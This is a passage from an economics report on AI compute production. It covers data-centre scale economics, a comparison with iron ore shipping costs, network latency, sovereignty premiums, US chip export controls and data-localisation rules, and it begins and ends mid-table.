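| 1 gigawatt | $9.6 billion | 0.3% |

Expanding a data centre from 10 to 100 megawatts greatly reduces its cost per chip-hour, but a 100-megawatt site costs only about 3 per cent more per chip-hour than a gigawatt site. A trade cost of 3 per cent would therefore make a local 100-megawatt site as cheap as imports from a gigawatt site abroad. If the fixed costs were $100 million instead, the difference between the two sites would be about 9 per cent. On these assumptions, the minimum efficient scale is around 100 megawatts, or perhaps a few hundred.

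Data centres have much weaker economies of scale than fabs, even though a gigawatt data centre costs more than an average TSMC plant. A company can buy servers a rack at a time, and half as many racks do roughly half as much work for half the money. Data centres are also fairly interchangeable, whereas a fab set up for power chips can't make advanced logic, according to the OECD.

Sites under 100 megawatts may already provide a significant amount of AI compute in total, according to Epoch AI. This is only weak evidence that small sites are efficient, because almost any site can make money while chips are scarce.

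The efficient size of a region is larger than that of a single data centre. Cloud providers usually run several data centres within a region, so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't stop the service. A provider that wants three data centres of 100 megawatts each needs enough demand for 300 megawatts. The data centres can share network connections, spare parts and repair crews.

### How many efficient sites the world can hold

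At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI estimates provided 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. If its chips were about as energy-efficient as everyone else's, the world had 13 to 19 gigawatts. That has probably grown to 30 or 40 gigawatts, assuming the world's compute has roughly tripled since then and the average chip now does about a third more work per watt.

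| World AI capacity | Sites of 100 megawatts | Sites of 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 13–19 gigawatts (end of 2025) | 130–190 | 13–19 |
| 30–40 gigawatts (end of 2026) | 300–400 | 30–40 |

The world has 48 plants for advanced logic, but they span several generations of technology, and a plant for one generation can't simply switch to another. The number for any single generation is much lower. TSMC aims to make 165,000 3-nanometre wafers a month (Zeng, 2026, *Foundry 2.0*), the output of about five average plants.

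A country with 1 per cent of world demand would need 1,650 of those 3-nanometre wafers a month, which would keep an average plant only 5 per cent busy. It would need 300 to 400 megawatts of AI compute, enough for three or four sites of 100 megawatts. It would have to import the chips but could run them at home for little more than the lowest possible cost.

If a data centre had to be a gigawatt to be efficient, a country would need about 3 per cent of world demand to fill one. If demand followed the size of the economy, only six or seven countries would have enough: the United States, China, Germany, Japan, India, Britain and perhaps France. If 100 megawatts were sufficient, a country would need only 0.3 per cent, and around forty would qualify. The efficient size matters a lot for small and medium-sized countries, but even a gigawatt minimum wouldn't explain why one country has almost three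 quarters of the world's compute.

### Large firms with many sites

Economies of scale are much stronger for the firm as a whole. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and every large operator writes its own data-centre software. Suppose designing chips and writing software costs a company $2 billion a year, however many sites it has. That would add 5 per cent to the other costs of a company with four gigawatts of capacity, about what Google may have had at the end of 2025, but it would triple the costs of a company with a single 100-megawatt site. A small company therefore has to buy standard chips and software from others.

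Large operators also tend to waste less electricity. Google's data centres used 9 per cent more electricity in 2025 than their computing equipment alone, while the average for sites of at least 30 megawatts is 44 per cent more. Google therefore needs about a quarter less electricity than the average such site for the same computing, which lowers the total cost of compute by around 2 per cent. Google can use the same designs in any country.

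Under these conditions, Brainard's model predicts that companies will have plants in many countries, so a few companies could dominate compute production while their data centres spread widely. TSMC also gains from being a large company, but its plants have to be large too, so it can't cheaply open one in every country where it has customers.

AI developers don't need to own large fleets either. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. A developer can combine sites that belong to several owners, and a small national operator can rent its capacity to a large developer.

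So far, though, American companies have kept about 90% of their chips in the United States. Because economies of scale at individual data centres are weak, these companies could spread their chips across more countries at little extra cost, but this doesn't give them a reason to do so.

### Reasons why sites might stay concentrated

The calculation above may miss advantages that grow with the number of sites in one country. A company that keeps building in the same country can give the same construction crews steady work, and it has more influence with local power companies. Discounts on chips don't depend on building in one country, since a hyperscaler can negotiate one price and send the chips anywhere.

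Construction skills may matter more. Suppose that the cost of building data centres fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the total built, as it does for memory chips, and that everything builders learned stayed in their own country. A country that had built sixteen times as much as another would be four doublings ahead, and its construction costs would be 59 per cent lower. Land, buildings and utilities make up about 13 per cent of the yearly cost of compute, so the total would be about 8 per cent lower, a bigger advantage than halving the price of electricity. This is probably an upper limit, because experienced contractors work abroad and hyperscalers reuse their designs there.

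The strongest evidence that data centres need to be large to be efficient is that companies keep building larger campuses. A five-gigawatt campus is planned in Abu Dhabi, and xAI wants to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used across all its sites at the end of 2025. If sites had to be five gigawatts to compete, today's AI capacity would fill only six to eight of them, and there would be almost as few data centres as plants that make 3-nanometre chips.

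But companies have other reasons to build this big. They want very large training clusters, and large power connections are so hard to get that a company with one has a strong reason to use all of it. Both reasons may weaken as developers get better at training across sites and grid queues shorten. Size also has disadvantages, because a campus of several gigawatts may need new power stations and transmission lines, while a 100-megawatt site can often use existing grid capacity.

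## Transport costs: iron ore, and network distance for compute

A 100-megawatt data centre can produce compute at nearly the same unit cost as a campus ten times its size, so a trade cost of a few per cent could be enough to keep production near users. Transport, the most obvious trade cost, accounts for between a tenth and a third of what Chinese steel mills pay for imported iron ore. But sending text from an AI chip across an ocean adds only about 0.1 per cent to the cost of producing it, although the delay matters for some uses.

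### Where iron ore comes from

Iron is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and companies mine its ore in about 50 countries, according to the US Geological Survey's *Iron Ore Statistics and Information*. The agency's yearly summary, *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), puts the world's resources at more than 900 billion tonnes, over 300 times annual production.

Rich iron ore is relatively scarce. The world's iron ore resources average less than 30 per cent iron, while the ore behind the benchmark price contains 62 per cent. China's reserves average about 18 per cent, so a Chinese miner has to dig up and process at least 3.4 tonnes of rock to get one tonne of benchmark ore. The best Australian and Brazilian ore needs little more than crushing.

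The table shows the eight largest producers, with shares calculated from Tuck's figures.

| Country | Share of output, 2025 | Share of reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 37.6% | 28.9% |
| Brazil | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| India | 11.9% | 2.7% |
| China | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Iran | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Russia | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| Canada | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| South Africa | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The concentration index for iron ore is about 1,980 for output and 1,540 for reserves. Australia's reserves are less than half as large under the stricter standard that its mining companies use, and using that lower figure would reduce the index for reserves to about 1,230 and widen the gap. Oil output, by contrast, is less concentrated than oil reserves.

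### From local mines to bulk carriers

Iron ore is worth about ten cents a kilogram, and finished chip wafers roughly $150,000. Before cheap shipping, few steelmakers could afford to bring ore from far away. They also needed coal, and both materials lose much of their weight in the furnace, so by Weber's test a steelworks belonged near its mines. Germany's steel industry developed near the Ruhr coalfields, and France's near the Lorraine ore deposits. American mills were an early exception, because boats could carry Lake Superior ore most of the way to them.

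Bigger ships changed this. Doubling a ship's length, width and depth gives it eight times the capacity but only four times the hull surface, and the larger ship needs hardly any more crew. Ore carriers grew from a few tens of thousands of tonnes in the 1950s to around 180,000 tonnes for a standard large carrier today, and the largest hold 400,000. Japan had little ore of its own, so its steelmakers built mills at deep harbours and signed long-term contracts that helped finance new mines and railways in Western Australia.

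Freight costs determine which local mines survive. Australian mines' cash cost was about $33 per tonne of iron ore in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Australia expects iron ore exports to peak before easing*. Suppose a distant steel mill can buy ore from a local mine for $70 a tonne. If freight from Australia costs $40, Australian ore arrives at $73 and the local mine keeps its customer. If freight falls to $12, the Australian ore arrives at $45, and the local mine loses the sale unless world demand is high enough to require its ore too.

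The world currently needs many of the poorer mines. Ore delivered to the Chinese port of Tianjin averaged $99 a tonne in the first nine months of 2025, and at that price China can keep mining 290 million tonnes a year. The price is also far above Australian costs, and by Ricardo's rule the owners of the best Australian mines collect the difference as rent.

Cheaper transport concentrated mining at the best deposits and let steelmakers move closer to their customers. China now buys roughly three quarters of the ore shipped by sea, according to Reuters' *Australia flags risk to iron ore price from China state buyer* (2026). Data centres can also be built almost anywhere, but their output is even cheaper to ship than their inputs, so they don't have to follow their customers as steel mills did.

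### Freight from Brazil and Australia

In early December 2025, shipping a tonne of iron ore to Qingdao in China cost $25.30 from Tubarão in Brazil and $12.33 from Western Australia, according to SMM (2025), a Chinese metals-price service. Benchmark ore was selling for about $108 a tonne delivered, so freight was 23 per cent of the price on the Brazilian route and 11 per cent on the Australian one. The true shares are slightly higher because shippers also pay to move the water in the ore. The voyage from Brazil is about three times as long but costs only twice as much, since time in port costs the same on either route.

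The freight rate for iron ore from Brazil to China nearly doubled in 2026, from about $20 in January to $38.36 in early September. SteelOrbis' *Brazil-China iron ore freight rates reach multi-year high amid strong fundamentals* (2026) attributes the rise to higher fuel prices during the Middle East war, seasonal demand for steel in China, and tighter ore supply in the Pacific, which sent buyers to the Atlantic. The Rio Times' *Brazil Iron Ore Freight Jumps 57% in a Year* (2026) gives a third-quarter rate of $36.79, which would be about a third of a $110 delivered price. Two Brazilian producers, Usiminas and CSN Mineração, have cut output.

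In the delivered-cost formula, an Australian mine with production costs of $33 had a trade-cost factor of about 1.4 in December 2025. A Brazilian mine with the same production costs would have had a factor of 1.8 then and 2.1 in the third quarter of 2026. Brazil can still export because its best mines are cheap to run and the ore price is well above their costs.

### Simandou and the cost of reaching the coast

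Simandou, a mountain range in south-eastern Guinea, has some of the richest undeveloped iron ore in the world, containing about 65 per cent iron. The mining company Rio Tinto obtained exploration rights there in 1997, but Argus Media reported that the first cargo did not leave until 2 December 2025. Ownership disputes took up many of those years. The deposit also needed a new port and a railway of more than 600 kilometres, partly because the government wanted the line to end on Guinea's coast rather than take a shorter route through Liberia.

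A railway like this costs nearly the same whether it carries a little ore or a lot. Suppose the line and port cost $15 billion (an assumed round figure) and investors want a 10 per cent return over thirty years, which requires about $1.6 billion a year. That is $80 a tonne if the mine ships 20 million tonnes a year, which would make most ore unprofitable, but only $16 a tonne at 100 million. The cost of inland transport can therefore keep even an excellent deposit out of the market until someone is ready to develop it on a very large scale.

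An analyst quoted by S&P Global forecast that Guinea would produce 1.5 million tonnes of iron ore in 2025, around 20 million in 2026 and eventually around 100 million, which is equal to nearly 4 per cent of current world output. At that level, the concentration index would fall from 1,980 to about 1,720 if all of Guinea's ore replaced Australian ore, but only to about 1,890 if it replaced Brazilian ore.

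The effect on freight rates also depends on whose ore Simandou replaces. Guinea is much farther from China than Australia is, so replacing Australian ore would tie up more ships and could raise freight rates, as Argus Media points out. Replacing Brazilian ore could have the opposite effect. The railway cuts Simandou's transport cost, but it may make shipping more expensive for others.

### What it costs to send compute

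AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about four characters in English, or four bytes, so a chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 14 megabytes of text in an hour. Cloud providers charge ordinary customers close to 10 cents a gigabyte for data leaving their networks. At 10 cents, sending this text costs $0.0014, while producing it costs about $1.25, based on the earlier figures for a chip-hour. The trade-cost factor for freight is therefore about 1.001.

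Customers often send a model far more text than they receive. Even if they sent ten times as much as they received and paid the same rate for it, transport would add only 1.3 per cent.

Sending data also adds little to the cost of training. A training dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes and would cost $6,000 to send, while a finished model with a trillion parameters would cost about $200 to send. A large training run costs many millions of dollars.

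Video is the main exception. A camera that sends five megabits a second produces 2.25 gigabytes an hour, which cost about 22 cents to send at 10 cents a gigabyte. If one chip processed video from only that camera, transport would add 18 per cent to the chip's hourly cost. The share would be lower for large operators, which pay much less than 10 cents a gigabyte on their own cables, and higher if the chip handled several cameras, as it often can.

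Operators also use only about half the capacity of the undersea cables already laid, according to Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Moving bits instead of watts*. They found that a few routes, such as one in the Caribbean, could still fill up if AI systems exchanged a lot of images and video. Connecting a place with poor network links is also much cheaper than reaching Simandou. In parts of western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, new fibre links would add at most $0.18 per watt to the cost of building a data centre, which is usually about $10 per watt or more.

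### How much delay distance adds

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each 1,000 kilometres between the user and the data centre adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip of a request and its reply. At 6,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from New York to Frankfurt, the round trip takes 60 milliseconds. Qu and colleagues add 20 per cent because cables don't run in straight lines, which makes it 72 milliseconds.

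An AI model that generates 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to produce a 500-token answer. An extra 72 milliseconds of network delay lengthens that by 0.7 per cent. The delay is added only once, because the model sends each word as it is generated and all the words arrive equally late. It is more noticeable in the wait for the first word, which becomes 14 per cent longer if it normally takes half a second.

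Some tasks need many round trips. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, describe a system in which a user's request goes first to a nearby service node, a computer that directs requests, and then to a data centre that may be far away:

total delay = user to service node + *m* × round trip to the data centre + queue + model's computing time

Here *m* is the number of exchanges between the service node and the data centre. A simple question needs one exchange. An AI agent, which uses other software as it works through a task in many steps, may need hundreds if that software is near the user. At 72 milliseconds each, 200 exchanges add about 14 seconds. That delay is trivial in an hour-long programming task but annoying in a task that should take half a minute. The operator can avoid most of the delay by running the agent's software next to the model.

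### Which work can move

The table sorts AI workloads by how much delay they tolerate. The ranges for batch work, agents, chat and voice come from Luo and Yang, and the figure for machine control is an example. The last column assumes a data centre 6,000 kilometres away and ten exchanges for an agent.

| Workload | Tolerated delay | Share used up by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | No user is waiting | None |
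| Batch work, such as summarising an archive | Minutes to hours | About 0.1% or less |
| Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 1–14% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 5–14% |
| Voice and instant suggestions | 0.1–0.3 seconds | 24–72% |
| Machine control | 0.01 seconds | Far more than the limit |

Training can take place almost anywhere, as long as the chips working on a model have fast links to one another. Voice services are more sensitive to distance, because people expect a reply within a fraction of a second and the model needs some of that time to compute it. A data centre on the same continent therefore suits them better than one across an ocean. If a robot needs a response within 10 milliseconds and the computation takes five, the data centre has to be within about 400 kilometres, and in practice the robot's maker would probably put the chip inside the robot.

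Estimates of how much work has to stay local depend on how strict these limits are. Luo and Yang put fast chat in the same class as voice and allow 100 to 300 milliseconds in total, including the model's computing time. Users of today's chatbots regularly wait longer than that. Qu and colleagues assume that only 5 per cent of computing, such as controlling robots and safety systems, must stay close to the user. Neither paper's estimate of local work comes from a survey of actual AI use.

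### Moving computation instead of electricity

If data is so cheap to move, a company could build where electricity is plentiful and send the results to its customers, without waiting for new power lines. Two studies in 2026 tested the limits of this approach. Qu and colleagues modelled where companies might build new data centres, and Luo and Yang modelled how an operator might divide its work among existing ones.

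Qu and colleagues started with 12,445 data-centre clusters and projected demand for 2030. They estimated building costs in more than 4,000 regions, based on electricity, water, land, cables and financing. They then used a model covering 149 countries and 240,000 high-voltage lines to find the cheapest locations that could open on time. They combined four forecasts of data-centre growth with nine climate policies, and simulated how the system would operate hour by hour.

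For most work that responds to users, the model allows a round trip of 100 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of processing. This permits a distance of about 7,900 kilometres, enough to serve Frankfurt from either Virginia or Abu Dhabi. A quarter of the work on AI-type servers, and a tenth of the rest, is flexible work that can go anywhere in the world.

If companies relied on new power supplies near existing data centres, 10 to 15 per cent of world capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving the work elsewhere would let more than 95 per cent of that capacity open. It would also cut energy costs by 17 to 20 per cent and construction costs by 44 to 47 per cent. Carbon emissions from new data centres would fall by 38 per cent, mainly because work would move from the United States to Canada, where electricity is cleaner.

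Power is only about 8 per cent of the cost of a chip-hour, so a 17 to 20 per cent saving on energy lowers the total by about 1.5 per cent. The saving on construction is larger. In the slow-growth forecast, construction costs fall from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, not counting chips and servers. Spread over fifteen years at 6 per cent interest, the saving on a gigawatt of capacity is about $0.8 billion a year, or around 8 per cent of the yearly cost of compute. But the comparison is with sites that have to build their own power supply because the grid is full, so a company that already has a grid connection would save much less by moving.

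Where capacity moves in the model also suggests that cheap transport can concentrate production. In the slow-growth forecast, Canada gets 47 per cent of the relocated capacity because of its hydroelectric power, cold climate and cheap land, and Norway gets 18 per cent. With faster growth, the best sites fill up and Canada's share drops to 29 per cent, while much of Europe's relocated capacity goes to the Middle East.

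Delay hardly restricts these moves. Halving the limit to 50 milliseconds, which cuts the permitted distance to about 3,750 kilometres, increases the capacity left waiting by only around 3 per cent. The model's main weakness is that it leaves out data-location laws, security and distrust between countries, and covers data centres of all kinds, with AI accounting for only 15 per cent of their electricity use. Its results are better evidence of what networks and power systems would allow than of what companies will do.

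Luo and Yang's model is smaller and more stylised, with four classes of work and ten locations, including Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt, Dubai and São Paulo. For each hour, it assigns work according to electricity prices, carbon emissions, delay and the cost of moving it. The delays and data charges come mostly from Microsoft's cloud, but Luo and Yang chose the mix of work and each site's capacity themselves.

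In the main scenario, electricity costs fall by 8 to 10 per cent, which would cut the cost of a chip-hour by less than 1 per cent. Almost 99 per cent of the most urgent work and 78 per cent of ordinary online work stay local, but 69 per cent of background work and 79 per cent of batch work go to sites chosen mainly for their energy. The largest single flow, about 6 per cent of all work, is from Virginia to Oregon, so work can move to cheaper power without crossing a border.

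Moving a conversation to another data centre partway through also adds costs, because the new site must either receive the language model's intermediate results from the earlier text or calculate them again. Data charges and extra copies of the language model add to the cost. When the site-selection model considers only electricity prices, 51 per cent of the work moves and the power bill falls by 10.7 per cent. With high moving costs, only 29 per cent moves but the saving is still 7.8 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from the work that is easiest to move.

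Allowing more delay so that operators can serve more distant customers also has diminishing returns. The share of work that moves rises from 23 per cent under the tightest delay limits to 51 per cent under the loosest, but the savings level off once the best sites are within reach.

### China's trial

China has been trying to move computation inland since February 2022, when the government approved a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most of the country's users and technology companies are near the east coast, while the interior has cheaper land and more spare electricity. The plan named eight hubs, four of them in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. These four were to handle storage, backup and non-urgent analysis, while the eastern hubs would keep finance, video calls and most of the work of answering users. The government sorted work by acceptable delay, much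 as Luo and Yang did.

The delay over these distances makes no practical difference for chat or training, but it matters for financial trading and other work that the planners had hoped to connect. Horinger in Inner Mongolia is about 400 kilometres from Beijing, which adds roughly 5 milliseconds of delay. Zhongwei in Ningxia is about 1,650 kilometres from Shanghai, which adds roughly 20 milliseconds. The government later set a target of 20 milliseconds for connections between hubs, and on the longest routes the cable alone accounts for nearly all of that.

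Companies have built large sites in western China, including Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger and a site in Guizhou where Apple's Chinese partner stores iCloud data. Power is also available there. In Qu and colleagues' model, about 90 per cent of the capacity that moves to China can use the public grid, because the country has recently built so many power stations and transmission lines.

Finding customers has been harder. News reports in July 2025 said that many new data centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity and that the government planned a network to sell the surplus. Local governments had encouraged construction ahead of demand, and sites with different makes of chip were difficult to combine into one service. The figures include some facilities whose quality was too low to attract AI developers in any location.

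These difficulties arose within one country, with a single legal system and a government that wanted the programme to succeed. Cheap power and a fast cable were not enough to fill a data centre that lacked suitable chips or committed customers. An operator that brings its own computing work, as Huawei can in Horinger, avoids much of this problem. An American hyperscaler building in Canada or Norway would too.

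## Legal, security and trust limits on trade in compute

Sending an AI model's text across an ocean adds only about 0.1 per cent to the cost of producing it, but some buyers won't use a foreign data centre even at a large discount. Governments also limit which countries can import AI chips and which data can leave their territory. These barriers can spread compute production or keep it concentrated. For example, production spreads if buyers in every country distrust all foreign suppliers, but stays with the established producers if buyers distrust only newcomers.

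### The sovereignty premium

The sovereignty premium is the extra cost a buyer attaches to compute from a country it does not trust or control. A hospital that worries about a foreign government reading its records, for example, might still use a data centre abroad if the price were low enough. The premium raises the trade-cost factor *t* in the delivered-cost formula, as freight does for iron ore.

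The premium depends more on politics than on distance, and a buyer can apply it to some countries and not others. Suppose a buyer can choose between a site at home, one in the United States, and one in a country that has cheap power but is new to the business. The table uses invented figures to show what a chip-hour would cost this buyer at each site.

| Sovereignty premium | Home site | American site | Newcomer's site | Cheapest |
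|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.40 | $1.30 | $1.20 | Newcomer |
| 20% on the newcomer only | $1.40 | $1.30 | $1.44 | American |
| 20% on both foreign sites | $1.40 | $1.56 | $1.44 | Home |

A buyer who distrusts only the newcomer will pay a premium for American compute, which protects the American producer from the newcomer's lower prices. If the buyer distrusts both producers, production moves to the buyer's own country.

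### A trade model of 85 countries

In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) asked whether developing countries with cheap electricity could export compute. In the model, each of 85 countries has a limit on how much it can supply and a production cost made up of electricity, hardware and construction. Buyers compare delivered prices, and when the cheapest producer has no capacity left, they turn to the next cheapest, much as farmers do in Ricardo's example.

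In Lokshin's model, training can take place in any country, but inference carries a trade cost for delay. Lokshin models this as an iceberg cost and calculates it from measured round-trip times between countries. Buyers also add a sovereignty premium that differs for each pair of countries. Lokshin corrects for governments selling electricity below cost, which makes their countries look like cheaper producers than they are.

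Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the unit cost of compute and has a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, even after correcting for subsidies. But when the model includes the sovereignty premium, nearly all of their potential exports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, disappear.

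Expensive finance has a similar effect. Lokshin estimates that a cost of capital ten percentage points above a hyperscaler's adds about $0.29 to a local operator's cost per chip-hour, four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. The estimate looks reasonable. A chip that costs $40,000 to install and lasts four years has to bring in $1.32 an hour if investors require a 6 per cent return and $1.63 if they require 16 per cent, a difference of $0.31.

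Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres, enough for about 3,600 H100 chips if they held nothing else. It has attracted almost no foreign investment in the industry. Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most, although their costs are only average. Another World Bank study, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that institutions and risk help determine which countries specialise in cloud services.

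### How far to trust the model

The result depends on the size of the premium, which is hard to measure because buyers seldom put a price on distrust. Production costs are so close together that a 20 per cent premium would remove the cheapest countries' advantage, while a 5 per cent premium would leave much of it. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists inputs that include World Bank scores for the rule of law and regulatory quality, and Lokshin's own estimates of data-centre capacity and grid reliability. World Bank staff reran the code and got the same results, which checks the calculations but not the inputs.

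Kyrgyzstan's tiny industry is weak evidence for the premium. The country has few customers of its own, and while chips are scarce, companies care more about opening data centres quickly than cheap power. It has also long been in one of the groups of countries that need an American licence to import advanced chips.

The disadvantage in finance applies to local operators, whereas a hyperscaler that builds in a developing country brings its own cheap capital, and many of its customers already trust it. Less familiar companies can still build large projects despite distrust. Lokshin reports that Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment.

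Cheaper hardware would also weaken the result. If a chip cost $20,000 to install instead of $40,000, electricity would make up about 15 per cent of the cost of compute instead of 8 per cent. Production costs would then differ more between countries, so cancelling the advantage of cheap power would take a larger premium. The premium probably varies by task, since a company that trains a model on public text has less to protect than a bank analysing its customers' accounts.

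### American export controls at the end of 2026

The American government can restrict compute production in other countries because the leading AI chips depend on American technology, wherever they are made. It has gradually tightened its controls on China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. A company can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The sales must not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

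Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. About 10 per cent of the world's computing power is in China, but Chinese companies have access to about 12 per cent, so they may rent about 2 per cent abroad. A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

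The threshold is low enough that about 760 H100s, which draw only about one megawatt, reach it. The rule multiplies each chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes, and limits the total to 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Data centres that already serve these customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

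The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption lets compute production spread to new countries while American companies keep ownership.

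The same rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports. Most European countries aren't on any of the remaining lists, so American export controls don't explain why Europe has so little AI compute.

### Power without chips in China

China has the electricity to produce far more compute than it does. If its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, they would draw about three gigawatts, less than the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but even doubling the power use would raise the cost of compute by only about 8 per cent at ordinary electricity prices. Cheap power in Inner Mongolia could offset part of that increase.

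Chips are harder to replace, and Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger suggests this is because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The American controls also limit what foreign factories can make for Chinese designers, and the November rule leaves those factories fewer ways to show that a chip does not need a licence.

American permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip has done little to relieve China's chip shortage. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). One reason is that the Chinese government limits imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) expected it to allow some purchases to ease a shortage of chips for training, without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

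The first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them have to stay outside mainland China. Together, the two full allowances would have increased the compute in China by about a tenth. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

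Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November even though it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace."

These restrictions raise the concentration index substantially. If China had 20 per cent of the world's compute instead of 10, and the United States had 62 per cent instead of 72, the index would be about 1,040 points lower. In the long run, the restrictions could reduce concentration instead. American controls and Chinese import limits both give Huawei and its Chinese competitors a protected home market, which helps them pay for larger factories and better designs. If they catch up, China could equip its own data centres and sell chips to countries that can't get enough from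 Nvidia.

### Data that has to stay at home

Some laws restrict where companies can keep or send data. India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment records in India since 2018. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows companies to send personal data abroad only under conditions meant to keep it protected. A storage rule may still let companies process the data in another country, so it does not necessarily require them to use local AI compute.

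Such rules could create small, expensive sites. A country with 1 per cent of world demand now needs 300 to 400 megawatts of AI compute. If a tenth of that work had to stay in the country, it would need only 30 to 40 megawatts. Fixed costs of $30 million a year, as assumed earlier, would add 8 to 10 per cent to unit costs at a site of that size, compared with about 3 per cent at 100 megawatts.

But the owner has a reason to make the site bigger, because once the protected customers have paid the fixed cost, serving other local customers adds only running costs. A rule that applies to a tenth of demand could therefore bring home considerably more than a tenth of production.

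A foreign company that runs a data centre in the buyer's country is still subject to the laws of its own country. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) points out that under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even if the data centre is in another country. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar effect. Both governments could also order their companies to cut off a foreign customer. Buyers who fear this need the supplier, as well as the data centre, to be based in a country they trust.

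### Who owns the cloud in other countries

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also studied why some countries host mostly American cloud data centres and others mostly Chinese ones. In October 2023 they counted the availability zones of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. An availability zone is roughly one to three large data centres. Of the 526 they found, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries or territories. American companies owned 219 of those 316, and Chinese companies owned the other 97.

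They then estimated how a country's relations with the two powers affected the odds that a zone there was American. For trade, they compared imports from the United States with imports from China. They counted a country as cooperating with the United States if it belonged to NATO or had the status of a major American ally, and as cooperating with China if it had a role in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. They counted it as in conflict with either power if the two had been on opposite sides of a military dispute since 1990.

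The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation shift, a typical difference between countries. The last column shows the result for a country where American and Chinese ownership would otherwise be equally likely.

| Shift | Odds that a zone is American | Chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Imports towards the United States | × 1.46 | 59% |
| Cooperation towards the United States | × 1.35 | 57% |
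| Conflict towards the United States | × 0.67 | 40% |

Exports made no clear difference. Trade and security together explained the pattern much better than either did alone. Taiwan, for example, imports far more from China than from the United States, but all its zones were American.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host governments influence the outcome more than pressure from the two powers does. If each power had been using its cloud companies to extend its control over countries hostile to it, those countries should have more of its data centres, but they have fewer. This reasoning is plausible but indirect, since a company may also avoid a hostile country for commercial reasons.

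The statistical evidence is limited too. The sample has only 37 places, and the effects are no longer statistically significant after controlling for other differences between countries. The count is also out of date, because Amazon has since opened cloud regions in Malaysia and Thailand, which had only Chinese zones in 2023. Host governments have less freedom with AI compute than with ordinary cloud services, because the American government now decides whether many of them can import the chips.

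In the census, at least three quarters of the American companies' zones were outside the United States, whereas these companies keep about nine tenths of their AI chips at home. Zones differ greatly in size, so the contrast in capacity is probably smaller. Still, the ordinary cloud has spread widely while remaining in the hands of a few companies, and inference could spread the same way as more customers ask for a local site.

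### Government-backed domestic compute

Many governments are subsidising domestic compute, buying chips or promising to become customers, because they want more than a foreign company's data centre on their soil. The strongest argument for this is that a country can keep months of oil in reserve but cannot store compute. If a foreign supplier cuts off its compute, every service that depends on it stops at once. In December 2021, a brief accidental failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia disrupted banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras.

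In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that domestic compute can be useful but argues that most governments haven't decided what they want it for. He distinguishes four possible aims.

| Aim | Case for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
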